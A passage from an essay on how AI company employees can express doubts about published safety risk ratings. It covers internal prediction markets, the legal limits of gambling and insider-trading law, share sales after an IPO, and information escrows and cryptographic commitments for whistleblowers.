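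Observers would also learn very little from the outcome. If someone thought yearly risks of 0.1% and 2% were equally plausible, a year without a catastrophe should lower their probability for the 2% figure only from 50% to 49.5%. Abaluck therefore recommends also asking about more frequent events, such as security incidents short of disaster and the benchmark results of unreleased models. Observers could use these to check whether the forecasters were any good, although contracts on unreleased models would have to stay inside the company to protect its secrets.

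| A contract that pays if… | Settles within | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| a named outside reviewer rejects the report's "low" rating by June | Months | The reviewer may be wrong |
| the company's next risk report raises the rating | Months | The company controls the result |
| outside testers defeat a named safeguard within 30 days of release | Weeks | It covers only one part of the safety claim |
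| the model contributes to a catastrophe by 2029 | Years | Doubters nearly always lose, even if they are right |

The first contract is probably the best, but "rejects" needs a definition. METR agreed with Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion about automated research but criticised the evidence for it, so traders on both sides could have claimed victory. The contract could instead require the reviewer to answer a fixed question, "Do you agree that the risk is low?", and specify what happens if the reviewer declines to answer.

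The price would still be a forecast of the reviewer's verdict. To turn it into a forecast about the claim itself, one has to know how good the reviewer is. Suppose the reviewer rejects 50% of wrong claims and 5% of right ones. If w is the chance that the claim is wrong, then

price = 0.50 × w + 0.05 × (1 − w).

A price of 0.14 would imply that w is 20%. But if the reviewer catches only 10% of wrong claims, the price can only range from 0.05 to 0.10, however worried the staff are. An employee who knows of a serious problem that the reviewer will never see even has an incentive to bet that the reviewer will accept the claim. The contract therefore works best when the reviewer can read the unredacted report.

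*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* criticises public betting sites for a similar problem. People bet on which company will have the best model by a certain date, and those bets are of little use for forecasting AI's economic effects.

### Bad prices and bad incentives

Few people know enough to trade well on a risk report, and most of them are busy. An automated market maker lets even one of them move the price, but the price then reflects only that person's opinion. Abaluck suggests giving employees seed money that they must use to trade. Koch's results are encouraging, since its 57 traders averaged 220 trades each and forecast well. But most of its markets settled monthly, which kept people interested, and one contract every six months might not.

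A manager could place bets to move the price to a reassuring level. With b = 100, pushing "the reviewer will reject the rating" down from 0.40 to 0.10 means risking about 139 points to win 41. If 0.40 was the right price, a colleague who pushes it back up can expect to gain 31 points, so attempted manipulation gives informed people an incentive to correct it. The laboratory evidence is mixed. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite one experiment in which manipulators did not reduce accuracy and another in which their effect depended on how traders' information was related. Correction by colleagues also fails if the manager has more points than everyone else combined, so each trader should start with the same number. Staff must also feel free to bet against their manager.

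That freedom depends on anonymity, and ordinary trading software provides little. Researchers used Google's records to link trades to people's jobs, projects, friends and desks. A company could use the same kind of records, or a public leaderboard, to find out who had bet against its safety claim. To make this harder, an outside operator could give staff single-use codes and pay any rewards privately. If everyone has to trade, having an account reveals nothing. Publishing prices only on fixed dates would protect traders as well as secrets, since a sudden jump could show who had just seen a test result.

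A forecast can also change the decision it predicts. Suppose a reviewer would reject a draft risk report 80% of the time, but managers will rewrite it if the price of a bet on rejection rises above 0.50, which cuts the chance of rejection to 10%. A price of 0.80 would be too high because it would trigger the rewrite, and a price of 0.10 would be too low because it would not. Traders who foresee this will keep the price near 0.50, so managers won't learn that the draft has an 80% chance of rejection. The company can avoid the problem by freezing the draft and settling bets on the reviewer's judgment of that version. Employees who correctly bet against the draft would then win even if the company later published a better one.

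Another common solution is a conditional contract, which cancels all trades if the company doesn't go ahead, but its price can mislead in a different way. If managers release a model only after private tests reassure them, the price will make the release look safe because it reflects only those cases, not what would happen if they released the model today.

Finally, an employee who holds "yes" shares gains from bad news and might delay a repair or mislead the reviewer to win. A contract on a reviewer's verdict at least pays nobody for an actual catastrophe. The operator can also cap each person's holdings and exclude the reviewer's staff and anyone who can decide the outcome alone. The most helpful safeguard is to keep rewards small. Google's prizes came to $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, which is trivial next to a researcher's salary and company stock. But a reward too small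 to encourage sabotage may also be too small to overcome an employee's fear of speaking up. A play-money bet puts little at risk, so it is closer to an unbacked statement than to a bet with real stakes. Its main advantage over a survey is that it builds a record of who forecasts well.

### Play money, prizes and cash

Under US law, markets with weaker incentives are easier to run. In most states, an activity counts as gambling only if it involves a stake, an element of chance and a prize. A market with free points and no prizes has neither a stake nor a prize. Google's raffle added a prize, but employees staked none of their own money, so it resembled a free prize draw more than a bet. The rules vary by place, and Ford could not offer prizes to participants outside the United States for legal and regulatory reasons.

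If employees stake their own money, the market looks much more like gambling and may also fall under federal commodities law. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, treats contracts on events as swaps. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, most individuals may enter into swaps only on a registered exchange, and a company's internal website isn't one. Registering would be far too expensive for a market with 200 traders.

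*Private Prediction Markets and the Law* (Bell, 2009) warns that laws written for futures, securities and gambling could limit or even outlaw private markets, but argues that careful design can keep them legal. Bell's *How to run enterprise prediction markets… legally* advises companies to require participation, keep good records and have traders agree before entering that the market does not deal in regulated instruments. The agreement is useful evidence of the market's purpose, but it cannot legalise a cash market that the law forbids.

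In *Gambling for the Good, Trading for the Future*, Bell writes that markets in scientific claims, which are similar to markets on safety claims, fit no existing legal category neatly and that no court has tested their status. In *Building Exits into CFTC Regulation* (2008), he proposed lighter federal rules for some private and non-profit markets, which could choose more regulation in exchange for protection from state gambling law.

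The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposes new rules for deciding which event contracts are against the public interest. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Event Contracts on Prediction Markets*, the proposed rules concern contracts on regulated exchanges, so they would not permit companies to run cash markets for staff. InfoLawGroup's *Is It All Just Gambling?* says that federal oversight may make a market legal but does not guarantee protection from state gambling law.

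Betting with free points for modest, company-funded prizes is therefore the most practical choice. An authorised internal market would also differ from the outside betting for which OpenAI dismissed an employee, because the company would have approved the questions and the use of confidential knowledge to answer them. The company should state this approval in the written rules.

### Prices as evidence in court

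In a US civil case, each side can generally demand relevant records from the other unless a privilege protects them. Those records could include an internal market's prices, related discussions and individual traders' accounts. Suppose a company publishes a risk rating of "very low" in a week when its staff put the chance of an outside reviewer rejecting that rating at 40%. A plaintiff injured by the company's model could use the price to argue that managers knew of serious doubts. California could also use it to argue that the rating violated SB 53, which bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were sincere and reasonable.

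The company could answer that the price was a forecast of a reviewer's verdict and not an estimate of danger, that the traders had little at stake, and that managers may have had good reasons to disagree. A low price could even help the company show that its rating was reasonable. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give to any of this, as there seems to be no published decision about an internal market on a safety claim.

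Companies cannot easily avoid the problem by keeping the market secret. Having a lawyer run the market would not automatically make its prices privileged, since privilege protects legal advice, not ordinary business forecasts. A company may delete old records on a routine schedule, but it must keep relevant ones once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. The operator should therefore avoid collecting traders' names.

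A company can most simply avoid creating a market price that could be used against it in court by not running the market. There is no public evidence that an AI company has rejected a market for this reason. The nearest documented case is Google, which refused to run markets on its most financially sensitive goals, but it was worried about insider information, not lawsuits. A cautious legal department could easily refuse markets on safety claims for fear of lawsuits. This would protect the company less than it might expect, because employees could still express their doubts in emails, which a plaintiff can also demand.

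A company has less reason to fear the market price if it promises in advance to publish that price with a written reply, because the reply would record its reasons for disagreeing before any lawsuit. Few companies are likely to make this promise voluntarily. Abaluck thinks AI developers could pilot forecasting schemes themselves but have too little incentive to reduce the gravest risks, so regulators will ultimately have to require such schemes. His main proposal is for forecasts to come from AI models with access to each developer's code and research notes, with employee markets as a supplement. A legal requirement would also stop companies from dropping a market once its price became embarrassing.

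## Outside bets, share sales and insider-trading law

An employee who doubts a safety claim could also bet on a public prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, or sell shares in the company. These trades risk real money, so they may be more convincing signals than bets on the play-money markets some companies run for their staff. However, the employees with the best-informed doubts are also the most likely to break the law if they trade.

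### What counts as insider trading

US insider-trading law comes mostly from court decisions under SEC Rule 10b-5, a general ban on deception in buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. A trade is illegal if the trader breaches a duty of trust by trading on material non-public information. Information is non-public until investors in general can get it.

The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event, meaning its importance to a reasonable investor, depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose an unpublished test makes it 30% likely that a company will delay its main product, and a delay would cut the share price by 10%. The expected loss is 3%, which most investors would want to know about.

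An employee who has read only the public risk report and thinks "low" should read "moderate" has no inside information, but a colleague who reached the same opinion by reading an unpublished test does. Under SEC Rule 10b5-1, people generally trade "on the basis of" inside information if they are aware of it when they trade, so the colleague cannot escape liability for selling shares just by explaining that the money was for a house.

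Courts use two theories to explain whom an inside trader deceives. Under the classical theory, directors and employees who trade their own company's shares deceive its shareholders, including the people who buy from them, by hiding what they know. Under the misappropriation theory, a trader deceives the source of the information by secretly using it for personal profit.

The Supreme Court endorsed the misappropriation theory in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client, Grand Metropolitan, was planning a bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million when the bid became public. He owed Pillsbury's shareholders no duty, but the Court held that he had defrauded his own firm and its client. It added that a trader who tells whoever supplied the information about the planned trade doesn't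 deceive them, though the trade may still be illegal for other reasons.

The classical theory doesn't fit event contracts well, because a contract on whether a company will release a model has no shareholders to deceive. The CFTC, which regulates these contracts, therefore relies on the misappropriation theory, which covers trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. The law firm Willkie (2026) traces the CFTC's authority to do so to section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and CFTC Rule 180.1.

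JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* points out that Rule 180.1 does not expressly prohibit insider trading. Commodity traders may generally use their own private information, as when a grain company hedges based on the size of its stocks. But unpublished test results belong to the AI company, so an employee who secretly uses them to place bets fits the misappropriation theory well.

### The dismissal at OpenAI

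In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee after investigating their activity on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, the company's chief executive of applications, told staff that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. A spokesperson said company policy forbids using confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets.

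OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the details of the trades, so outsiders don't know how much the employee bet or whether they won. The bets may have had nothing to do with safety, as they could equally have been about a product's launch date.

The data platform Unusual Whales had separately looked for suspicious bets on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, it flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades, based on factors such as account age, trading history and investment size. No public evidence connects these positions to the dismissed employee, and a lucky newcomer could fit the same pattern. But the method shows why an anonymous outside bet is a poor way to express doubt. Other people can learn much from the bet only if it looks like an insider's, but such a bet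 may also attract an investigation.

### Kalshi's cases and the rules since

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets provide a useful "signal". Yet Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange, bans insider trading. Its head of enforcement wrote in February 2026 that it had opened 200 investigations in the past year, more than a dozen of which had become active cases, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Names Insider Trading Violators Linked to MrBeast, Election Markets*.

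On 25 February, Kalshi published two of its cases, one concerning a former candidate for governor of California who had bet on his own election and the other a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast who had bet on the contents of forthcoming videos. The editor traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success, Fortune (2026) reported, and his employer dismissed him the following week. Kalshi suspended him for two years, took his $5,397.58 in profits and added a $15,000 penalty. Someone who expected the same profit and penalty would profit on average if the chance of getting caught were below about 26%. An AI researcher would have more reason to worry about losing their job and unvested shares.

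The law firm Katten distinguishes traders who can control an outcome from those who merely know it. An AI manager who helps decide a release date belongs to the first group, and an evaluator who has only read the test results belongs to the second. The prediction market Kalshi has a rule for each group. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel, one rule bars anyone who can decide or influence an event from trading on it, and the other bars employees of a contract's "source agency", the source of the information that settles the contract. If a contract settled on OpenAI's own announcements, the second rule would probably exclude all OpenAI staff, even those who had seen nothing confidential.

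In April, Kalshi announced cases against three more political candidates, and the CFTC filed its first insider-trading complaint over event contracts. According to Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, the agency accused a serving US soldier of using classified intelligence about a military operation to bet on Polymarket. The case was also the CFTC's first use of the "Eddie Murphy Rule". Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* says this rule bars anyone with access to the government's confidential information, including its own staff, from using it to trade futures, options or swaps. The rule could therefore also apply to someone who tests AI models for the government.

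Outside betting is also becoming less anonymous. According to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026), a new CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. Employers are restricting it too. GoDaddy extended its insider-trading policy to prediction markets in April, and AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reported similar limits at Apple in November. Intelligize relays a law firm's advice that companies forbid all bets on outcomes tied to the employer. Under such a ban, an employee could lose their job over a bet based entirely on public information.

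### The argument that insider trading exposes bad news

Henry Manne, a law professor, defended insider trading in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966). When people who know bad news sell their shares, the price falls towards what the shares are worth. The fall gives other investors a reason to suspect trouble, even if the company is hiding it. In a 2005 article, Manne compared insider trading with internal prediction markets, because both can give managers information scattered among their staff.

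Jonathan Macey, also a law professor, compared insider trading with whistleblowing in *Getting the Word Out About Fraud* (2007). Both can expose misconduct, and whistleblowers, like traders, may act out of self-interest. Traders lose money if they are wrong, which gives them a reason to check their suspicions. Macey argued that a company has no legitimate property interest in keeping a fraud secret, so one of the main reasons for banning insider trading does not apply to trades that expose fraud.

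In 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former officer of Equity Funding, which sold life insurance and mutual funds, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had fraudulently inflated its assets. Employees had already complained to regulators, who had not acted. Dirks investigated and discussed what he found with clients and investors, some of whom sold their shares. Within two weeks the share price fell from $26 to less than $15 and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in the stock. California's insurance authorities did not examine the company's records and find evidence of the fraud until after the halt.

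This argument is much weaker for AI safety claims, because frightening news about a model can be good news for shareholders. In August 2026, Anthropic privately estimated that AI was nearly doubling the speed of its research. That estimate might have alarmed someone worried about safety but encouraged an investor to buy. If the company's shares had been trading publicly, an alarmed employee might have expected to profit by buying more, and the rising price would have hidden the employee's doubt. A bet on a specific event avoids this ambiguity, but only if someone has listed a suitable contract.

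The trader's profit also comes from whoever took the other side of the trade, who may have done nothing wrong. The SEC can reward a whistleblower without this unfairness by paying them between 10% and 30% of the money collected in a case that brings in more than $1 million in penalties.

Macey's argument about property rights in information applies to fraud, but many doubts about risk ratings are honest disagreements. Keeping a dangerous test result secret can also protect the public, so an employee who trades on it may breach a duty that benefits both the public and the company.

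Trading can also give employees a reason to delay a warning. Suppose an employee learns that a company will cancel a release because of a dangerous flaw, and contracts that pay $1 on cancellation cost 25 cents. If the employee can spend $10,000 a day on them without noticeably moving the price, each day's 40,000 contracts will bring a profit of $30,000, so keeping quiet for ten days is worth $300,000. That delay may be too long if colleagues are using the flawed model, even if, as a defender of insider trading could argue, the employee will want the news out quickly once they have finished buying.

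### What ordinary employees' trades have predicted

Researchers have tested whether ordinary employees know things about their companies that investors do not. In *Information Distribution within Firms* (2003), Steven Huddart and Mark Lang studied when employees at seven companies exercised their stock options, which let staff buy shares at a fixed price. Employees often sell those shares immediately. Share returns over the next six months were lower after months when many employees exercised options than after months when few did. Junior employees' decisions were about as informative as those of senior staff.

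Ilona Babenko and Rik Sen found a similar pattern in purchases in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?* (2016). Companies whose ordinary employees bought more shares through staff purchase plans tended to have higher returns afterwards. But Shlomo Benartzi found no such foresight in a 2001 study of retirement accounts. Employees put about 40% of their discretionary contributions into company shares at the firms with the best returns over the previous ten years, and about 10% at the firms with the worst. These choices did not predict later returns, which suggests that employees were mostly following past prices.

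Many things besides private information affect trades. In a 1999 study of more than 50,000 employees at seven companies, Heath, Huddart and Lang found that option exercises roughly doubled when the share price passed its highest level of the previous year. In the studies that found predictive power, the combined decisions of many people predicted share prices, not accidents or errors in safety claims.

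A single employee's sale is therefore very weak evidence of doubt. Suppose 40% of employees sell shares in a given quarter if a safety claim is wrong and 30% do so if it is right, because many sell to buy a home or spread their investments. An outsider who starts with a 10% probability that the claim is wrong should raise it only to about 13% after seeing one employee sell. Even very large sales can have innocent explanations. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, each of its seven co-founders sold about $280 million in shares, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). An outsider cannot tell from the sales alone whether any founder doubts the company's risk ratings.

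### Four ways to act on the same doubt

Suppose an evaluator at a listed AI company has read unpublished test results that would matter to investors, and thinks the published risk rating is too low. The table compares four options for the evaluator. Its legal assessments are inferences from general rules, and a small change in the facts could alter them.

| Action | Inside information? | Purchase or sale? | Breach of duty? | Likely result |
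|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on a public market that the next model will be late | Yes, if the results affect the release date | Yes, of an event contract | Yes, by secretly using the employer's information | Probably illegal, and grounds for dismissal |
| Sells vested shares | Yes | Yes | Yes, towards the buyers | Probably illegal, unless a valid pre-set plan triggered the sale |
| Decides not to buy shares | Yes | No | No | Not insider trading |
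| Answers an unpaid survey about the rating | The evaluator has it, but a fixed answer need not reveal it | No | Depends on the confidentiality agreement | Not insider trading in ordinary circumstances |

Deciding not to buy is legal because the ban covers only purchases and sales. But it is nearly useless as a signal, because outsiders cannot see it and many employees do not buy anyway. In another study of staff purchase plans, Babenko and Sen found that only about 30% of employees took part, even though every employee would have profited.

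If the survey answer revealed inside information and someone else traded on it, the person who answered could share liability for the trade as a "tipper". In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), which arose from the Equity Funding scandal, the Supreme Court limited this liability to tippers who breach a duty for personal benefit. Secrist had tipped Dirks to expose a fraud, so he had not breached his duty in this sense, and Dirks was not liable either. An evaluator who answers an unpaid survey to warn the public is in a similar position. However, the benefit need not be money. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the Court confirmed that giving inside information to a relative who trades on it can be enough.

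Paying staff for answers would change the legal analysis, because prosecutors have won convictions against technology employees who took consulting fees for giving hedge funds their employers' unpublished figures. A survey organiser should therefore not pay staff for confidential insights or sell investors early access to the results. Publishing the totals to everyone at once also prevents any investor from seeing them first.

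### When an AI company goes public

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Insider-trading law already applied to sales of its private shares, but a public listing makes it far easier for employees to sell and gives many more investors a reason to watch what employees do.

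*'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. The company's 10 November filing listed further possible sale dates 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus, the document that describes the offering to investors, according to *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (EconoTimes, 2026). Heavy selling on one of these dates would mostly show that a restriction had ended. Outsiders would not see most individual sales, because US law requires only directors, senior officers and very large shareholders to report their trades publicly.

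Listed companies usually let most staff trade only during windows of a few weeks after each set of financial results. In July 2026, Anthropic was considering a stricter system that would require all employees to sell through pre-set trading plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. Whether Anthropic adopted the system has not been publicly confirmed. In these plans, called 10b5-1 plans after the SEC rule, an employee sets the amounts, dates and prices of future sales while unaware of any inside information. Ordinary employees must then wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and directors and officers must wait longer.

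An employee's sales under a pre-set plan reveal almost nothing about their current doubts. If someone adopts a plan in January and reads a worrying test result in February, a sale in March reflects only what they thought in January. Mandatory plans could still help the other channels. *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the original report, cites one person familiar with the discussions as saying that Anthropic wanted to keep sharing information freely among staff after going public. If employees cannot time their sales, the company has less reason to hide test results from them, so more of them can judge its safety claims.

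When a company goes public, it also makes new statements that staff might doubt. Anthropic told investors in its registration filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk warnings filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). One was that the models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) argues that Anthropic still plays down the danger considerably in the filing.

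An alarming remark by an employee doesn't necessarily contradict these warnings. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that before the listing, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced AI, said in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology "could cause human extinction". Investors could read much the same thing in the filing. The conflict would be more serious if the company described a danger as merely possible when staff knew it had already happened. In a 2021 case about a privacy flaw at Google, the Ninth Circuit held that investors could sue over a risk warning of this kind.

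A risk rating is an opinion. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), a company can be liable for an opinion in its registration filing if it omits facts about the basis for the opinion and the omission makes the statement misleading. But the Court said investors don't expect every known fact to support a company's view. In the Court's example, a company that says its conduct is legal doesn't necessarily mislead investors by omitting one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues approved. By analogy, a company could probably omit one evaluator's objection to a risk rating, but it would be much harder to justify omitting that 60 of the 150 employees who had read the full report thought the rating too low.

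An internal survey could therefore give a listed company a legal reason to revise its statements, or a reason not to survey staff at all. An unpublished result as striking as 60 out of 150 might also be material non-public information, in which case anyone who knew it would have to avoid trading until the company or the survey organiser published it.

Employees can also express a view by voting, without making a trade. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value but carry votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A staff vote could reveal disagreement, but employees can use it to challenge an ordinary risk rating only if the rating falls within those matters.

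Staff of a listed company also gain a federal protection that employees of private AI companies generally lack. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An Anthropic evaluator who reasonably believes that the company hid a dangerous test result to mislead investors can now rely on this law. It probably does not protect an evaluator who only thinks that a rating of "low" should be "moderate".

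## Statements held in escrow

An employee who bets against a safety claim or sells shares acts alone. An information escrow lets employees voice a doubt only if enough others share it. They deposit their statements with a third party, which might release a doubt about a risk rating only once five people have expressed it. If fewer do, nobody else learns what they thought.

### The fear of speaking first

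*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) sets out the theory, mainly for complaints of sexual harassment but also for whistleblowing. Many victims would support someone else's complaint but won't make the first one, because a lone accuser is easy to discredit and cannot know whether anyone will follow. Economists call this the penguin problem, after hungry penguins that gather at the edge of an ice floe, none wanting to dive first in case a killer whale is waiting.

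A person who deposits a complaint in escrow knows that it will go forward only alongside matching ones, but doesn't know whether any have already been deposited. Even if their deposits arrive months apart, depositors are in the same position as people who speak at the same moment.

Keeping the statements secret also makes them better evidence. After a public accusation, investigators have to ask whether later accusers are copying the first, but depositors cannot copy each other's statements because they have not seen them. Secrecy helps less when the statements are about a risk rating, because researchers who discussed the report with each other may share the same mistake.

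Ayres and Unkovic add that some victims stay silent because they are unsure whether what happened to them was harassment. AI researchers can be similarly unsure whether a worrying test result signals danger or is a normal part of the work. Learning that others independently reached the same view would help them decide.

### Twenty staff and a threshold of five

Suppose 20 employees have read the evidence behind a risk rating, and each doubter would speak openly only after four others had done so. Without an escrow, nobody speaks. Now suppose a holder will release the doubts once it has five, and each employee independently deposits one with probability 0.3. If X is the number of deposits, then

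P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4)], where P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(20−k).

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 20. The five probabilities in the brackets add up to about 0.24, so there is about a 76% chance that the holder releases the doubts.

If reluctance halves each employee's probability of depositing a statement, from 0.3 to 0.15, the statements are released only about 17% of the time. The rate falls steeply because the expected number of deposits drops from six, above the threshold, to three, below it. An escrow reduces the fear of speaking first, but it still fails if too many people are afraid to use it.

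Lowering the threshold to three would raise the chance of release from 17% to about 60%, but a release would be weaker evidence that the rating is wrong. Suppose each employee has a 30% chance of depositing a doubt if the rating is wrong and a 10% chance if it is right. A threshold of five then produces a release 76% of the time when the rating is wrong and 4% of the time when it is right. An outsider who initially saw a 10% chance that the rating was wrong should raise that estimate to about 66% after a release. With a threshold of three, the estimate should rise only to about 25%, because at least three employees would often deposit doubts even if the rating were right.

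The threshold also has to suit the size of the group. If 200 people can deposit statements and 5% of them would object to almost any rating, a threshold of five leads to a release about 97% of the time, even when the rating is accurate. A threshold of 20 would almost never lead to a release in that case, but would do so about 98% of the time if 15% of staff had doubts.

These figures assume that employees decide independently. Suppose instead that a rumour about the holder's security has an even chance of spreading. If it spreads, nobody deposits, and if it doesn't, each employee deposits with probability 0.6. The average deposit rate is still 0.3, but the chance of a release from the group of 20 falls from 76% to about 50%.

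### When an escrow reduces the number of warnings

An escrow can also attract people who would otherwise have spoken openly. Ayres and Unkovic simulated this using professors who had each harassed between one and four students. They assumed that an escrow with a threshold of two would attract some victims who would have complained directly and some who would have stayed silent. When 10% of victims would have complained directly without an escrow, adding one raised a harasser's average chance of being investigated from 27% to 31%. When 70% would have, it lowered the chance from 94.6% to 93.8%.

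The inputs were rough, since they came from informally asking professors and students what they thought victims would do. But the simulation also shows that most deposits can go unmatched. Nearly three-quarters did in the first version, and raising the threshold from two to three increased this to 97%.

An escrow is most useful when several people know about the same problem but few speak openly. Doubts about a risk rating often suit an escrow, because many employees may have read the full report. If only one evaluator has noticed a danger, a deposit about it could stay sealed indefinitely. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors turn a sealed statement into an individual complaint at any time. For an evaluator who can describe a specific danger, a legally protected report is usually a better choice than the escrow.

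Depositors could also choose their own thresholds. Ayres and Unkovic imagine five people who want at least 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4 people, including themselves, to come forward together. The first four deposits trigger no release. When the fifth arrives, four people would accept a group of four, so the holder can release their statements and keep the remaining one sealed. Ayres and Unkovic still prefer one threshold for everybody, because depositors might not understand why their statements stayed sealed after their own threshold had been met.

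### Release on a date or after an event

An escrow can release a statement on a set date or after a specified event, regardless of what other depositors do. Public figures give archives papers that must stay closed for a set number of years. In a software escrow, a developer deposits a program's source code, and the customer receives it if the developer goes bankrupt. An AI researcher could ask a holder to release a statement of doubt on 1 January 2028, or as soon as the company raises its risk rating.

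One person can use this design alone, and a sealed statement is more credible than a memory. After an accident, many people may sincerely recall having been worried, but a sealed statement shows who was worried beforehand. But the doubt may come out too late to prevent an accident. Managers might be more careful if they knew sealed doubts existed, but they could not respond to objections they had not read.

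The trigger for releasing a statement should be a public fact that the holder can check without judgement. A trigger such as "if the model proves dangerous" would leave the holder to settle the dispute that the escrow is supposed to inform. Event triggers also distort the record. If the holder releases doubts only after an accident, the public will see the doubts that proved right and never hear about the others.

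### Proving later what someone wrote today

A cryptographic commitment lets people prove what they wrote without giving the text to anyone. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. One common function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find two texts that produce the same string.

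Suppose an evaluator wants to record a doubt in December 2026:

1. The evaluator writes a statement, m: "I think the published sabotage rating is too low."
2. The evaluator's computer generates a random 256-bit number, r.
3. The computer joins r and m and calculates the hash, c = H(r, m).
4. The evaluator publishes c somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper advertisement, and keeps r and m private.
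5. A year later, the evaluator publishes r and m. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it equals c.

The random number stops people from confirming a guess at the statement by hashing it. Without it, a manager who suspected what the evaluator had written could hash "I think the published sabotage rating is too low" and a few thousand variations until one matched. If the statement were one of six fixed survey answers, six attempts would be enough. With the random number, the manager would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values (about 10⁷⁷) for each guess.

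A commitment proves that a text existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one its author wrote. An employee could commit to both "the rating is too low" and "the rating is about right", then reveal only the statement that events supported. Someone who made 1,024 commitments, one for each combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, could always reveal a perfect set of forecasts.

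An outside body can prevent this by verifying each employee and accepting one commitment per person on each question. It should also set a deadline for everyone to open their commitments, and readers should treat any left unopened as failed forecasts. Otherwise, people whose fears did not come true would have no reason to open theirs.

| Design | When others learn of the doubt | Needs other doubters? | Main weakness |
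|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold release | When enough colleagues have deposited it | Yes | A doubt that few people share stays sealed |
| Release on a date or event | On that date or after that event | No | The warning may come too late |
| Cryptographic commitment | When the author reveals the text | No | The hash alone warns nobody |

An employee can combine these designs by publishing the hash of a statement held in a threshold escrow, which would stop the holder from altering or replacing the statement later.

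### Callisto's matches

Callisto, an American nonprofit, runs an escrow for survivors of sexual assault. Its *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* describes an early version that held a student's report until another student named the same perpetrator, then sent both reports to their school. According to *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018), this version operated at 13 universities with more than 100,000 students in total. Survivors who visited the site were five times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't (six times, according to Callisto), and the average time before reporting fell from 11 months to four.

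These comparisons probably overstate the effect of the escrow. A student who visits a website about reporting is already more likely than others to report, and the site also let students report without waiting for a match.

Callisto opened its current system to every US college in autumn 2023. When two survivors name the same person, a confidential advocate contacts them, and they decide whether to report, seek other support or remain anonymous. Survivors in 49 states have created accounts. Callisto says that some matches have involved three or more survivors and some have linked people on opposite coasts, but these examples don't show how often matches happen.

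Letting people decide after a match gives them more control but makes the outcome less certain. If five employees match and each agrees to go ahead with probability 0.8, all five will do so only about a third of the time. Otherwise, those still willing must decide whether to continue as a smaller group than they wanted. Ayres and Unkovic would avoid this by forwarding matched complaints automatically. They also worry that if depositors could back out, some would file false statements to find out who else had complained.

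### Psst.org's safe for technology workers

Psst, a nonprofit founded in 2024, applies the idea to technology and government workers. CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025) describes a case that Psst's founders wanted to avoid repeating. Three whistleblowers at Meta each had part of a story about how the company moderated posts on the war in Gaza. Two went to different journalists and one apparently went to a civil society group, and the story never came out.

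Psst opened an encrypted online "safe" in January 2025. Employees can ask to speak to a lawyer immediately, or leave information that Psst will act on only if someone else submits a similar concern. They choose their industry, employer and subject from menus, and Psst's lawyers look for matches. TIME reported that Psst puts the two people in touch if both agree. A lawyer can then advise them, and Psst may take the story to a journalist it trusts.

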